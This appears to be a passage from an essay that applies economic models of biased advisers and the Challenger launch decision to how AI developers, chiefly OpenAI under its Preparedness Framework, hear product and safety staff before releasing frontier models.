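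She should also look at when testing stopped. If the product team regularly ends a series of tests after a good result, or the safety team after a bad one, the last result is a poor guide to the others in the series. It is more serious if registered tests are missing from the evidence at the meeting, particularly if their results would all have hurt the same side.

An adviser who admits something unfavourable may not have shown everything. *Strategic Argumentation*, which studies selective disclosure by people who cannot lie, gives the example of an advertisement for the database program dBase IV, in which the seller admitted that the program cost more than competing products and handled errors less well. A head of product may volunteer a minor fault to make the rest of his evidence more convincing. The chief executive can check by picking a few registered tests that the head of product did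 not mention and asking for their logs.

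## Keeping the two advisers independent

So far each adviser has decided for himself what to say. But in a company, the heads of product and safety work together for years and depend on the same superiors, so they can make a deal before the meeting or say whatever will help their careers. A manager or customer may also press an adviser to withdraw a warning before it reaches the decision maker, as happened the night before NASA launched the shuttle Challenger in 1986.

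### Bargains before the meeting

If two opposed advisers both know the state, they cannot both gain from a false report about a single release, because any change that helps one hurts the other. But they can both gain by trading one decision for another.

Suppose the company is about to release two models, and the advisers' biases are again 1/12 and −1/12. The head of product cares twice as much about the first model as about the second, and the head of safety cares twice as much about the second as about the first. They agree to recommend a release that is 0.028 too wide for the first model and 0.028 too narrow for the second. Each gains more on the model he cares about more than he gives up on the other, so his total loss, weighted by how much he cares about each model, falls by about 11 percent. The chief executive gets both releases wrong because the advice is unanimous. The self-serving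 test can't detect this, because it applies only when the second adviser objects.

Martimort and Semenov (2008), in *The Informational Effects of Competition and Collusion in Legislative Politics*, study a different kind of bargain, in which two interest groups lobby a legislature and each knows only its own preferred policy. The legislature wants the average of the two groups' preferred policies, plus a margin for the sake of everyone else. Unlike the chief executive discussed so far, it can commit to a rule before it hears from the groups.

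In a company, the two advisers might be the heads of consumer and business products. Each knows how strictly, on a scale from 0 to 1, the company should monitor use to suit his own customers. The chief executive wants somewhat more monitoring than the average of those two levels, because the public benefits from it too.

If the two heads report separately, her best rule is to take the middle of their two figures and a third that she fixed beforehand, but never to go below a set minimum. Neither head can gain by lying. If his true figure is the middle one, he already gets what he wants, and if it isn't, lying can only move the decision further from it.

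If the two heads tell each other the truth and report jointly, they act like a single adviser whose preferred figure is the average of theirs. The decision-maker then does best to adopt their joint figure unless it falls below a minimum, which is higher than when the heads report separately.

Whether separate or joint reports are better for her depends on the margin. Suppose the two heads want 0.20 and 0.50. With a margin of 0.05, the right decision is 0.40. Separate reports lead to 0.50 and a joint report to 0.35, which is closer. With a margin of 0.15, the right decision is 0.50, and separate reports lead to it. The joint figure of 0.35 is below her minimum, so she chooses 0.45. Separate reports often lead to the higher figure, which suits a decision maker who wants much more monitoring than the heads do.

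The table gives her expected loss under the best rule for each case. With no advice it would be 0.042.

| Margin she adds to their average | Separate reports | Joint report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| 0.10 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| 0.15 | 0.011 | 0.018 |
| 0.20 | 0.013 | 0.026 |

She does better with separate reports once the margin exceeds about 0.11, but the groups prefer to combine until it reaches about 0.22. Between those two values, she would have to keep them apart against their wishes.

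A joint report is only this good if the partners are honest with each other. Martimort and Semenov also consider groups that don't trust each other and pay a broker to arrange a common position. Each group understates its gain from the deal so that it can pay less, and the joint figure ends up well below their true average. Such a coalition is always worse for the chief executive than separate reports. Even with a margin of zero, her expected loss would be 0.029, nearly three times as much as with separate reports.

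In this model both groups lean the same way on average. For groups with opposite leanings, Martimort and Semenov only conjecture that it is better to keep them apart.

### The case for comparing notes

Advisers sometimes give better advice when they share what they know with each other. *Independent versus Collective Expertise* (Catonini, Kurbatov and Stepanov, 2019) shows this for advisers who have no stake in the decision and only want to appear competent.

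Suppose two advisers each run a test that is right 70 percent of the time about whether a model is fit for release. Everyone starts out 75 percent sure that the model is fit, and the truth will come out later. An adviser whose test indicates that it is unfit is still 56 percent sure that it is fit. He is more likely to look right if he says "fit", so he does. His colleague would do the same, so the chief executive learns nothing from either.

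Suppose the advisers compare results before reporting. If both tests point to danger, the probability that the model is fit drops to 36 percent, and they report the danger. If the tests disagree, the probability is still 75 percent, and they report as though both tests had gone well. The chief executive learns only whether both tests pointed to danger, but if she must either release the model or hold it, that information reduces her error rate from 25 percent to about 20 percent.

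| How sure everyone is beforehand that the model is fit | What separate reports reveal | What a joint report reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | Both results | Whether both tests pointed to danger |
| 75 percent | Nothing | Whether both tests pointed to danger |
| 85 percent | Nothing | Nothing |

At 60 percent, each adviser trusts his own test more than the general opinion, and separate reports reveal more. The extra detail is useful if the chief executive has a safe middle option, such as delaying the release for more tests, which she might choose when the results are split. If she can only release or hold, she makes the same choice with or without it.

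The changeover comes at 70 percent, the accuracy of a single test, and joint reports stop working at about 81 percent. Adding advisers lets joint reports keep working at higher levels of confidence. It doesn't do the same for separate reports, because an adviser's reason for going along with the general opinion doesn't depend on how many other advisers there are.

Biased advisers may also reveal more in a group. Catonini and colleagues describe a 2002 theoretical model by Asher Wolinsky in which each adviser holds one piece of the evidence. Suppose five employees each have an even chance of having a favourable finding, which they can show or hide. The chief executive would release the model if there were at least three such findings, but the employees would want at least four. An employee's finding changes her decision only if it is the third, and in that case he would rather she held the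 model back, so he hides it. If three employees talk to each other and learn that they all have favourable findings, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one of the other two has one as well, so they would probably show theirs.

Neither model requires the advisers to agree on a recommendation. In Catonini and colleagues' model, the advisers can report separately to the decision maker after sharing their results, and she still learns as much as from a joint report. A chief executive could therefore let the heads of product and safety see and discuss all the test results, but ask each for his own recommendation. This wouldn't stop them from bargaining in private, but it would give them no official occasion to do so.

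### Advisers who want to look competent or loyal

An adviser who speaks second can be swayed by the first speaker as well as by the general opinion. Suppose a model is equally likely to be fit or unfit. The first adviser, who is right 75 percent of the time, says it is unfit. The second, who is right 70 percent of the time, has evidence that it is fit. After combining his evidence with the first adviser's opinion, he puts the probability that it is fit at 44 percent. If he mainly wants to be proved right, he also says it is unfit, and the chief executive never learns that the evidence was divided.

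Advisers may also be tempted to agree with a superior. If the chief executive judges her advisers before anyone knows how a release turned out, she has little except her own view to compare their advice with, so agreeing with her makes an adviser look both able and loyal. She can reduce this temptation by keeping her view to herself until both have spoken.

Bag and Sharma (2016), in *Secret Sequential Advice*, ask whether outsiders, such as future employers, should be able to find out who recommended what. In their model, two advisers speak in turn to a decision maker, who always knows what each one said. The advisers care only about how able outsiders think they are. If the advice is public, each adviser's reputation depends on his own advice, and an early opinion tends to stifle a later one, especially when advisers are generally good. If the advice is secret, outsiders see only the decision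 and whether it was right, so both advisers benefit from a correct decision.

They find that the decision maker never does worse with secret advice and sometimes does better. When advice is secret, a second adviser who knows his information is good can sometimes change a decision that he would have left alone if advice were public. Letting both advisers revise their recommendations also helps, as does asking each how reliable his information is. With secret advice, either method can bring out everything the advisers know, and both work in the same cases, but asking about reliability takes half as many steps.

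Bag and Sharma contrast their result with a 2007 model by Bauke Visser and Otto Swank, in which openness is better. In that model, unlike theirs, outsiders never learn whether the decision was right. They see only whether a committee went ahead with a project, and they take going ahead as a sign that its members were well informed and agreed. Secrecy then encourages the members to hide their disagreements and go ahead. In another 2007 model, by Gilat Levy, committee members tend to conform to prevailing opinion when they vote in secret and often go against it when they vote openly.

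A release decision has features of both situations. Outsiders will probably find out whether a model was dangerous if the company releases it, which favours secrecy, but they may never know if the company holds it back. Secrecy also makes little difference to an adviser whose career depends mainly on the chief executive, because she hears his advice either way.

### The Challenger teleconference

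The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) reconstructed how a warning was lost in a single evening. The shuttle's two booster rockets came in segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints. Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed them. On 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature would be about 26 degrees Fahrenheit (−3 °C) at launch the next morning. They feared that cold, stiff O-rings would seal too slowly.

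At about 8:45 that evening, staff at Thiokol in Utah, at Marshall in Alabama and at the launch site in Florida began a teleconference. Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching below 53 degrees (12 °C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice.

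NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, disputed the engineers' reading of the data. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objections. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, told the Commission that he found this statement clear and knew Hardy meant it.

Hardy's assurance gave Thiokol something close to a veto. It probably also put more pressure on Thiokol, since anyone who wanted to launch now had only Thiokol's recommendation to change.

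Kilminster asked for five minutes to confer privately, and the break lasted about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against launching and stopped when they felt that nobody was listening. Boisjoly remembered no engineer speaking in favour. Four managers then made the decision among themselves. The most senior, Jerald Mason, asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat".

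At about 11 p.m. Kilminster told NASA that Thiokol now recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. At the launch site, another Thiokol manager, Allan McDonald, kept arguing for a delay, but the NASA officials there told him it was not his concern and that they would pass his points on.

Before Challenger's launch, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, about the ships that were to recover the boosters, but did not mention the concern about the O-rings. Aldrich, the launch director and two other senior officials later testified that they had known nothing of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said that he would not have launched if he had known. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

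The officials who approved the launch received unanimous advice and couldn't tell how the agreement had come about. Thiokol's engineers and managers had started out with different views, but only the managers' view reached the officials, presented as the view of the whole company.

The argument had also reversed the burden of proof. Thiokol normally had to show that its boosters were ready to fly, but Lund testified that its staff found themselves trying that evening to prove that the boosters would fail, and they couldn't. Boisjoly had been trying to get the relevant test data since October, but he still had no numbers when NASA asked him to quantify his concern, and this lack of data counted in favour of launching.

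Mason, however, said that Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him, and Hardy called the discussion normal for a flight review. The evidence was also less clear than it looks in hindsight, because hot gas had leaked past a seal on a flight at 75 degrees too. The Commission still concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer.

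### Can opposition be assigned?

If genuine opponents give way under pressure, a decision maker might appoint a devil's advocate to argue the other side. In cheap talk, his objections are unlikely to tell her much because, like an extremist, he objects whatever the state is. He can still be useful if his job is to find evidence she can check, as Dewatripont and Tirole's partisans do.

In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers had people work on a problem after hearing either someone who really held a minority view or one of three kinds of devil's advocate. Those who heard the genuine dissenter came up with more and better solutions than those who heard any of the devil's advocates. This was true even when they knew that the advocate believed the view he had been appointed to argue. In another experiment that Nemeth and colleagues published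 that year, a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

These experiments measured how much a dissenter stimulates other people's thinking, not how much a decision maker learns from a better-informed adviser. Still, they suggest that a chief executive should look for someone who actually disagrees before assigning anyone the role of dissenter.

In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), the political scientist Alexander George argued that an American president should hear a structured debate between advisers who hold different views. He named three conditions. The advisers must not be too unequal in influence, competence, information, staff or bargaining skill. The president or someone close to him must take part, to supervise the debate. And there must be enough time for a real exchange. George also wanted an official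 to manage the process, for example by strengthening a poorly represented side, without arguing for a policy himself.

The teleconference fell short on all three. Thiokol depended on NASA for business, and its engineers depended on their managers. Nobody with authority over the launch as a whole took part. The argument began in earnest about thirteen hours before the scheduled launch, and the managers settled it in half an hour.

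### Four safeguards and what they cost

**Separate reporting lines** prevent the head of product from deciding the head of safety's pay or promotion. But if safety staff work apart from the engineers who build the models, they may take longer to hear about problems. A head of safety whose career depends only on the dangers he finds may also become more biased, and so a less useful check on the head of product. People can also use reporting lines as an excuse for not passing on a warning. The director of Marshall heard at about 5 a.m. that some Thiokol staff had advised against the launch and that the matter was settled. He did not tell Aldrich, and explained to the Commission that this was not the reporting channel.

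Each adviser can also put his view in writing before the meeting. Thiokol did this, and NASA had the engineers' charts when the teleconference began, but a later fax with the managers' recommendation replaced them. The decision maker should therefore receive any revised recommendation together with the original and a note of which new fact changed the adviser's mind. This takes time, and an adviser who has put his view in writing may be reluctant to change it because he could look incompetent. If the chief executive wants to hear two opposed advisers in turn, the second must also be free to respond to the first. She can ask both to write down what they observed and how reliable it is, and leave the recommended figure for the meeting.

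Direct access to the final decision maker would have let McDonald or Boisjoly take the warning to Jesse Moore, Aldrich's superior and the top NASA official in the launch decision chain. But it would also send more disputes to the top. Mulloy testified that his level dealt with many problems that never went to Aldrich or Moore, and a programme with thousands of parts could hardly work otherwise. Direct access also weakens the managers who are bypassed. If appeals are unlimited, a head of safety who always wants a narrower release will appeal every time, and the chief executive will stop paying attention. She could guarantee a hearing only when someone has overruled or reversed a written safety recommendation, or allow each adviser a few appeals a year so that he saves them for the worst cases.

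Recording dissent requires asking each person individually. When Reinartz asked the whole teleconference whether anyone disagreed, the easiest response was to stay silent, and Boisjoly said nobody had polled him. If each engineer had answered by name, the record would have shown that the recommendation to launch came from the managers.

Such a record gives advisers a reason to object as insurance. If a release goes badly, the person who warned against it looks wise, and if it goes well, people may forget the warning. The company's lawyers may also discourage frank entries, because a court could later order the company to hand them over. Bag and Sharma's result suggests keeping the record from outsiders when the outcome will show whether the decision was right. When the company holds a model back, however, Visser and Swank's argument supports showing the record to an outside reviewer, which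 may be the only way to find out whether the advisers really agreed.

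## What AI developers' rules say about hearing safety staff before a release

Several AI developers have published rules for deciding whether a powerful model is safe enough to release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists accountability as an element these policies share. Accountability here means that a developer intends to have internal and external oversight of how well it carries out its policy. A developer could have such oversight without arranging for its leaders to hear two opposed advisers.

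An appendix to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out who advises the company's leaders on severe risks, who decides, and what the board can do afterwards. OpenAI notes that the two reports central to its procedure parallel those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as of early 2025. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) introduced the third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as the company's most comprehensive approach yet to severe risks. But companies with similar reports and aims may still hear their advisers very differently. METR stresses that each policy is unique, so we can't infer from OpenAI's rules who gets to speak at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

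### Which of OpenAI's rules apply

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from 15 April 2025. In May 2026 the company added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer document refers readers to the appendix of the older one for details of who decides on releases.

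OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company thinks the framework, most of which dates from 2023, no longer fits the systems it is building. By Constantin's account, the most concrete part of the announcement was a new way of monitoring models, meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity, which adds about 20 percent to the computing needed. Monitoring can give safety staff more evidence, but it doesn't change who presents that evidence or who decides.

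There is no clear sign that OpenAI has published its rewritten Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, still used the existing framework to classify a new model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, gave early guidelines for documenting the safety of training runs and said the company was working on a framework to codify them, which may or may not be the rewrite. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no post titled as a new Preparedness Framework between 7 October and 9 November, but this is weak evidence because the company could have published the rewrite at another time or under another name. Unless it has, the April 2025 version still applies.

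### How safety advice reaches the chief executive

OpenAI's main adviser on severe risks is the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders from different functions. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the members and the chair. Members serve one-year terms, and he can reappoint them.

The group advises on a limited set of dangers. The Preparedness Framework tracks whether a model could help people make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks, or could speed up AI research. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers manipulation and loss of control over a model, and its definition includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A head of safety who feared a lesser harm would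 have to raise it another way.

Before a release, staff run a fixed set of automated tests and compare the results with warning levels that they chose in advance. The group receives the results in a Capabilities Report. It can conclude that the model has or hasn't reached a dangerous level of capability, or ask for closer study, such as having experts try to misuse the model.

A second document, the Safeguards Report, lists the ways the release could lead to severe harm and the safeguards the company plans to use against each. It also gives evidence of how well those safeguards work, assesses the remaining risk, and describes any notable limits of the information.

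After reading both reports, the group can recommend release or ask for more tests of the safeguards. If it finds the safeguards inadequate, it can recommend stronger ones or a different kind of release, such as access for a few vetted customers. Proposing limited access gives the chief executive an option between full release and none.

The group sends its recommendation and reasons to the chief executive before the final decision. OpenAI promises to document the reports the group receives, its decision and its reasoning. This record would preserve the original evidence even if a later recommendation replaced the first, as one did before the Challenger launch.

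### Who can overrule whom

The chief executive, or the person he designates, makes the final decision, can reject the group's advice, and decides whether to accept any remaining risk. The company promises not to release a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until safeguards have sufficiently minimised the risk, but he makes the final judgement within management on whether they have.

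OpenAI's chief executive can decide without the safety advisory group's participation. OpenAI says the group has no power to "filibuster", meaning that it can't block a decision by delaying its advice. This prevents a safety adviser who wants to withhold every model from doing so by never finishing his report. But it also means that the group isn't guaranteed a hearing. The framework doesn't require an emergency, or any other condition, before the chief executive can go ahead without it.

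The group does have the final say on one preliminary question, which is whether a model falls under the framework when that is unclear. This makes it harder for a product team to avoid a safety review by calling a major change a minor update.

The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of OpenAI's board of directors, is above the chief executive. It has "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and require reports from management. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also oversees the kinds of risk that EU law covers.

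Nothing in the text automatically triggers these considerable powers. If the chief executive rejects the group's advice, he doesn't have to tell the committee, and the group doesn't have to appeal. The committee may learn of the dispute through regular requests for reports, or it may find out only after the release. A stronger rule would send the group's written recommendation to the committee whenever the chief executive rejected it, and delay the release until the committee had read it.

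The table sets out OpenAI's answers to the main questions about a hearing, along with what its rules leave open.

| Question | OpenAI's written rule | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who advises on safety? | The Safety Advisory Group | Which functions its members come from |
| Who speaks for the product? | Nobody named | Whether anyone makes a formal case for release |
| Who decides? | The chief executive or someone he designates | How he should weigh risk against benefit |
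| Is the safety advice written? | Written reports go to the group, and the company documents its decision and reasoning | Whether the chief executive reads the reports himself |
| Does it come first? | It comes before the final decision, unless he decides without the group | Whether he hears the commercial case earlier |
| May either side reply? | The group may ask for more tests | Whether safety and product staff may answer each other |
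| Does dissent reach the board? | The board's committee can review decisions and ask for reports | Whether anyone must tell it about a disagreement |
| What happens on disagreement? | The chair settles it within the group, and the chief executive decides whether to follow the group | Whether minority views go any further |

### Where the commercial case comes in

Neither of OpenAI's frameworks explains how the chief executive should hear the case for releasing a model. He presumably hears a good deal about customers, revenue and competitors, but no rule determines who tells him, when, or what evidence they must bring. Someone from the product team could therefore speak to him before the group reports, afterward, or both.

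The timing could affect the safety advice. If the company has already planned a launch date, the group's members know what the chief executive hopes to hear. They have some reason to agree with him, since he appoints them and can decline to renew their terms.

Commercial considerations also shape the safety advice itself. OpenAI asks its safety advisory group to make recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk of severe harm. The group must also consider how much risk other companies' models already create. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI must announce it publicly, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's.

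Whether a safeguard is good enough is often a matter of judgement, and a group asked to minimise disruption may be inclined to resolve doubtful cases in favour of release. The request need not distort the advice, however. If two safeguards work equally well, the group should recommend the one that interferes less with the product.

The chief executive may then count the product's interests twice, because the group's recommendation already makes a concession to them. Suppose the right point on the release scale is 0.40. The group recommends 0.45 to limit the disruption, and the head of product separately asks for the 0.483 he wants. A chief executive who splits the difference, as many participants in the experiments did, chooses about 0.467. If the group had instead asked for 0.317, as a head of safety with a bias of −1/12 would like, the midpoint would have been 0.40.

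There is still a reasonable case for hearing only the group. If its members come from different parts of the company, their biases may largely cancel out. When small errors are possible, a single adviser with a bias below about 0.05 serves the decision maker better than two with biases of 1/12 and −1/12. So if the group is nearly neutral and the chief executive relies on it alone, OpenAI may not need a second adviser.

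It would be hard to know whether the group is that neutral, though, and the head of any company is unlikely to ignore what product staff tell him. If he is going to hear the commercial case anyway, he would do better to hear it in a form the group can see and answer.

The chief executive also can't tell how the group reached its recommendation. Suppose half of its members want to hold back a model and half want to release it, and the chair recommends a release with extra safeguards. The framework doesn't require the group to pass on the dissenting members' reasons, so he may not learn that several members preferred no release. When advisers with opposing biases all sit on one committee, he loses the benefit of watching them check each other.

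### Leanings and moderation

OpenAI's chief executive chooses the group's members, so he probably has a good idea of how they lean, but outsiders don't. When the framework came out in April 2025, the newsletter Obsolete reported that the framework did not identify the members, although a spokesperson named the chair, Sandhini Agarwal. Members serve for only a year at a time, so the group's leaning may also change between releases, but rotation prevents a permanent faction from controlling the advice.

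A moderate adviser can name a finding that would make him argue against his own side. OpenAI has partly done this in writing for its safety group. If a model stays below all the warning levels, the group may conclude that no further action is needed. If a model is dangerous but the group is confident in the safeguards, it can recommend release. These rules make it awkward for the group to oppose every model regardless of the evidence.

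The rules don't bind the company completely, because it also relies on what it calls holistic judgement. The safety group might doubt a test that a model passed, and sometimes it should. But an extremist could raise a new doubt every time, and the chief executive would have to decide which doubts were serious.

No comparable rule tests whether the product side is moderate. Nobody has to state in advance what result would lead them to recommend holding a model back. The company could ask the head of product to do this when testing begins. If the model later produced the result he named, he could hardly argue for release without explaining why he had changed his mind.

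### Replies

If a report is weak, the group can ask for more tests, which usefully gives the staff who prepared it a chance to answer. But opposed advisers are kept honest by replies to each other's claims, and OpenAI's rules don't provide for product staff to object to the group's recommendation in its presence, or for the group to respond to a demand forecast.

If product staff object in private, the chief executive can ask himself whether the objection is self-serving, but the group can't tell whether he has done so. If its members suspect that each of their recommendations will move some way towards release before he decides, they have reason to recommend more caution than they think necessary. He might then discount their advice, and they would exaggerate further.

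It would help if the chief executive also sent the group's recommendation to the head of product, asked for any objection in writing, and showed that objection to the group. The exchange doesn't have to be open-ended, as long as the group can correct factual errors and identify claims it can't check.

He could also announce beforehand what he will do if the two sides still disagree. The framework leaves this choice entirely to him, so neither side knows whether he will compromise, keep the current level of access or follow one of them. For dangers the group cannot rule out, he could promise to keep a model's release limited until further tests are done. Because he can break this promise, the advisers would take it seriously only if the board's committee had to review any exception.

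### Evidence that others can check

OpenAI's procedure comes closest to meeting the theory's conditions in how it uses evidence. Staff set the warning levels before testing, so others would notice if someone moved them after an inconvenient result. A missing result would be easy to spot because every covered model goes through the same automated tests. The Safeguards Report must also mention notable limitations, so presenting an incomplete set of results as complete would break the rules.

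Those who want to release a model bear most of the burden of proof. Once the model reaches a "High" level, someone has to show that its safeguards are adequate. OpenAI writes in the *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has treated models as dangerous when it could not rule out that they were, even without direct evidence. It also treats test results as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. These defaults are sensible for a company that fears releasing a dangerous model more than delaying a safe one.

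The evidence still has gaps. The framework doesn't specify who writes the Capabilities Report, which matters if the author reports to someone who wants the launch to go ahead. The group may consult outside experts but doesn't have to. OpenAI promises independent tests of capabilities only if it thinks a release warrants them and they are "available and feasible". The chief executive is also responsible for funding the work on safeguards, so his budget decisions affect how much evidence he will see.

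The commercial case has no evidence requirements, so the chief executive may be comparing a carefully documented danger with an unsupported promise of large benefits. This might make him more cautious, because the safety evidence is stronger, or less cautious, if everyone can see the weaknesses in the safety reports but nobody scrutinizes the commercial forecast.

In November 2026 OpenAI began to let outsiders examine some of its evidence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors to work inside the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can see some of the same material as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each assessment requires. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own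 tests.

The terms also bar Apollo Research from publishing information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

These assessors' access doesn't include a right to be heard before a launch, and their first assessments concern models during training and internal use. They could still make the safety review before a launch more reliable by showing the Safety Advisory Group, the board or the public where OpenAI's internal evidence is wrong.

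### What is known about practice

The written rules describe what OpenAI has promised to do, but there is much less information about what it does before a release. In the same April 2025 article, Obsolete quoted a former employee who had found safety procedures "very siloed" and could never really tell what the company had promised or whether it had done it. This is one person's recollection of the period before the current framework. The article also cited a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. A company spokesperson suggested that such descriptions weren't very fair and said that its safety practices were still rigorous. The framework sets no minimum time for testing or for the group to consider the results, so either account could be consistent with it.

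The outside assessments have already led to a dispute over whether OpenAI is keeping its word. In September 2026, chief executive Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of that promise. The criticism seems fair, since the assessors receive only what each project needs, though thezvi allows that the pilot could lead to fuller access later.

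The board's committee is somewhat more independent of the chief executive than it was at first. According to Obsolete, Altman was one of its original members in May 2024 but had left by September, when Zico Kolter, a board member and professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Altman's departure removed a conflict of interest, since the committee reviews decisions the chief executive is responsible for. That doesn't show how often the committee asks to see the group's advice, or whether it has ever recommended reversing a release.

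The public would not necessarily learn of this under OpenAI's disclosure rules either. For major releases, the company promises to publish its test results and the reasoning behind its decision, with any redactions it thinks necessary. It doesn't promise to publish the group's recommendation or to announce that the chief executive rejected it. Employees have a better chance of finding out, because they can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive information. They could compare this summary with what the company released and, if they suspected a breach of the rules, report it through the internal procedure for raising concerns.

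## Release decisions and staff disputes in 2026

No public record shows what advice OpenAI's leaders heard in meetings before any 2026 release decision. Outsiders can see who reports to whom, what the company released, which reasons it gave, and what happened to some of the people who advised it. They can use these facts to judge whether product and safety staff were likely to reach the chief executive separately, and whether either side had reason to hold back.

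### Safety and research under one head

In July OpenAI put its safety teams under the same executive as its research teams. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, Chief Research Officer Mark Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems for two years, was leaving, and Saachi Jain temporarily took over his post. OpenAI had now placed its safety organisation under a research lead twice in less than two years.

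Chen wrote that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. This would help because a safety team that has followed a model's training knows where the model behaved oddly and can look there. It can also object before anyone has promised customers a launch date. A team that first sees the model two weeks before launch can do little more than run the tests it has prepared.

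Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product than one that reports separately. A joint head can also settle a dispute between research and safety before the chief executive hears about it.

The loss from a merger depends on how the joint head leans. A chief executive can do better with one nearly neutral adviser than with two opposed ones, so a merger could improve the advice. But if the joint head is as keen on release as the head of product, nobody with the opposite leaning is left to point out that bias.

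Under OpenAI's written rules, the Safety Advisory Group still sends its own recommendation to the chief executive, so Glaese was not the only channel. But the pay and promotion of the staff who gather evidence for that group may now depend on someone who is also responsible for getting models finished.

According to The Next Web, OpenAI had already closed its Superalignment team in May 2024, its AGI Readiness team that October and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. Each closure may have had a good reason, but together they make it harder for safety advisers to build a track record. A head of safety earns some trust when his warnings prove accurate over several releases, and much of that trust is lost when he leaves and others take over his team's work.

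### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team worked out whether models posed catastrophic risks and how to contain them. According to The Next Web's account of the report, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with different people responsible for biological and for cyber risks.

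OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team. A spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report. The Next Web admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, and noted that neither side disputes that the work was divided among senior specialists. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the team for about five months, moved to studying the implications of self-improving AI.

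One argument for dividing the work is that a central team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them, whereas a specialist who sits with the engineers can raise a problem while they are still building. But then no single team sees all the risks together.

Suppose a company would hold back any model with more than a 5 percent chance of causing severe harm. Its specialists in cyber, biological and self-improvement risks each estimate a 4 percent chance in their own field, and none objects. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one happening is about 11.5 percent, which is above the limit, so someone has to combine the estimates. According to OpenAI, Jain is well placed to do this. The Safety Advisory Group could do it too, but a chief executive who only hears three people say "no objection" may not think of it.

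The two accounts also differ on reporting lines, which matter more than the team's name. The Next Web wrote that senior people inside the teams that ship the product now make the judgement, while OpenAI's spokesperson said they report to the head of safety. In the first arrangement, a risk specialist and the head of product would answer to the same people and probably develop the same bias, so the chief executive would gain little from hearing both.

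### A partial release of GPT-6 Astra

In early August, OpenAI slowed work on its next model, GPT-6 Astra, out of concern that the model's cyber capabilities had reached the level the company calls critical. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, classified the model as OpenAI's first at that level. OpenAI began releasing it two days later but said only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

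The decision was about how much of the model to release. Two opposed advisers can agree on a middle option such as restricting one set of functions. Product staff can still sell the model to ordinary customers, and safety staff can keep its strongest hacking abilities away from most people, so both might prefer this to a full release or none.

Outsiders can learn very little about the hearing from its outcome, though. If a company releases a model at 0.60 on the release scale, the head of safety may have recommended 0.60 and the head of product may have agreed. Or they may have asked for 0.40 and 0.80, and the chief executive may have split the difference without learning much from either. Or the head of safety may have asked for 0.60 with nobody present to argue for more.

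The Next Web observed that OpenAI had not said who made the August decision. It also noted that the company showed restraint just after the reported end of the team most associated with producing it, but said this sequence did not prove a connection. If the *Financial Times* was right that the team had ended, the slowdown is some evidence that a warning could still reach someone with the authority to act on it, though by OpenAI's account the team was still there to give the warning.

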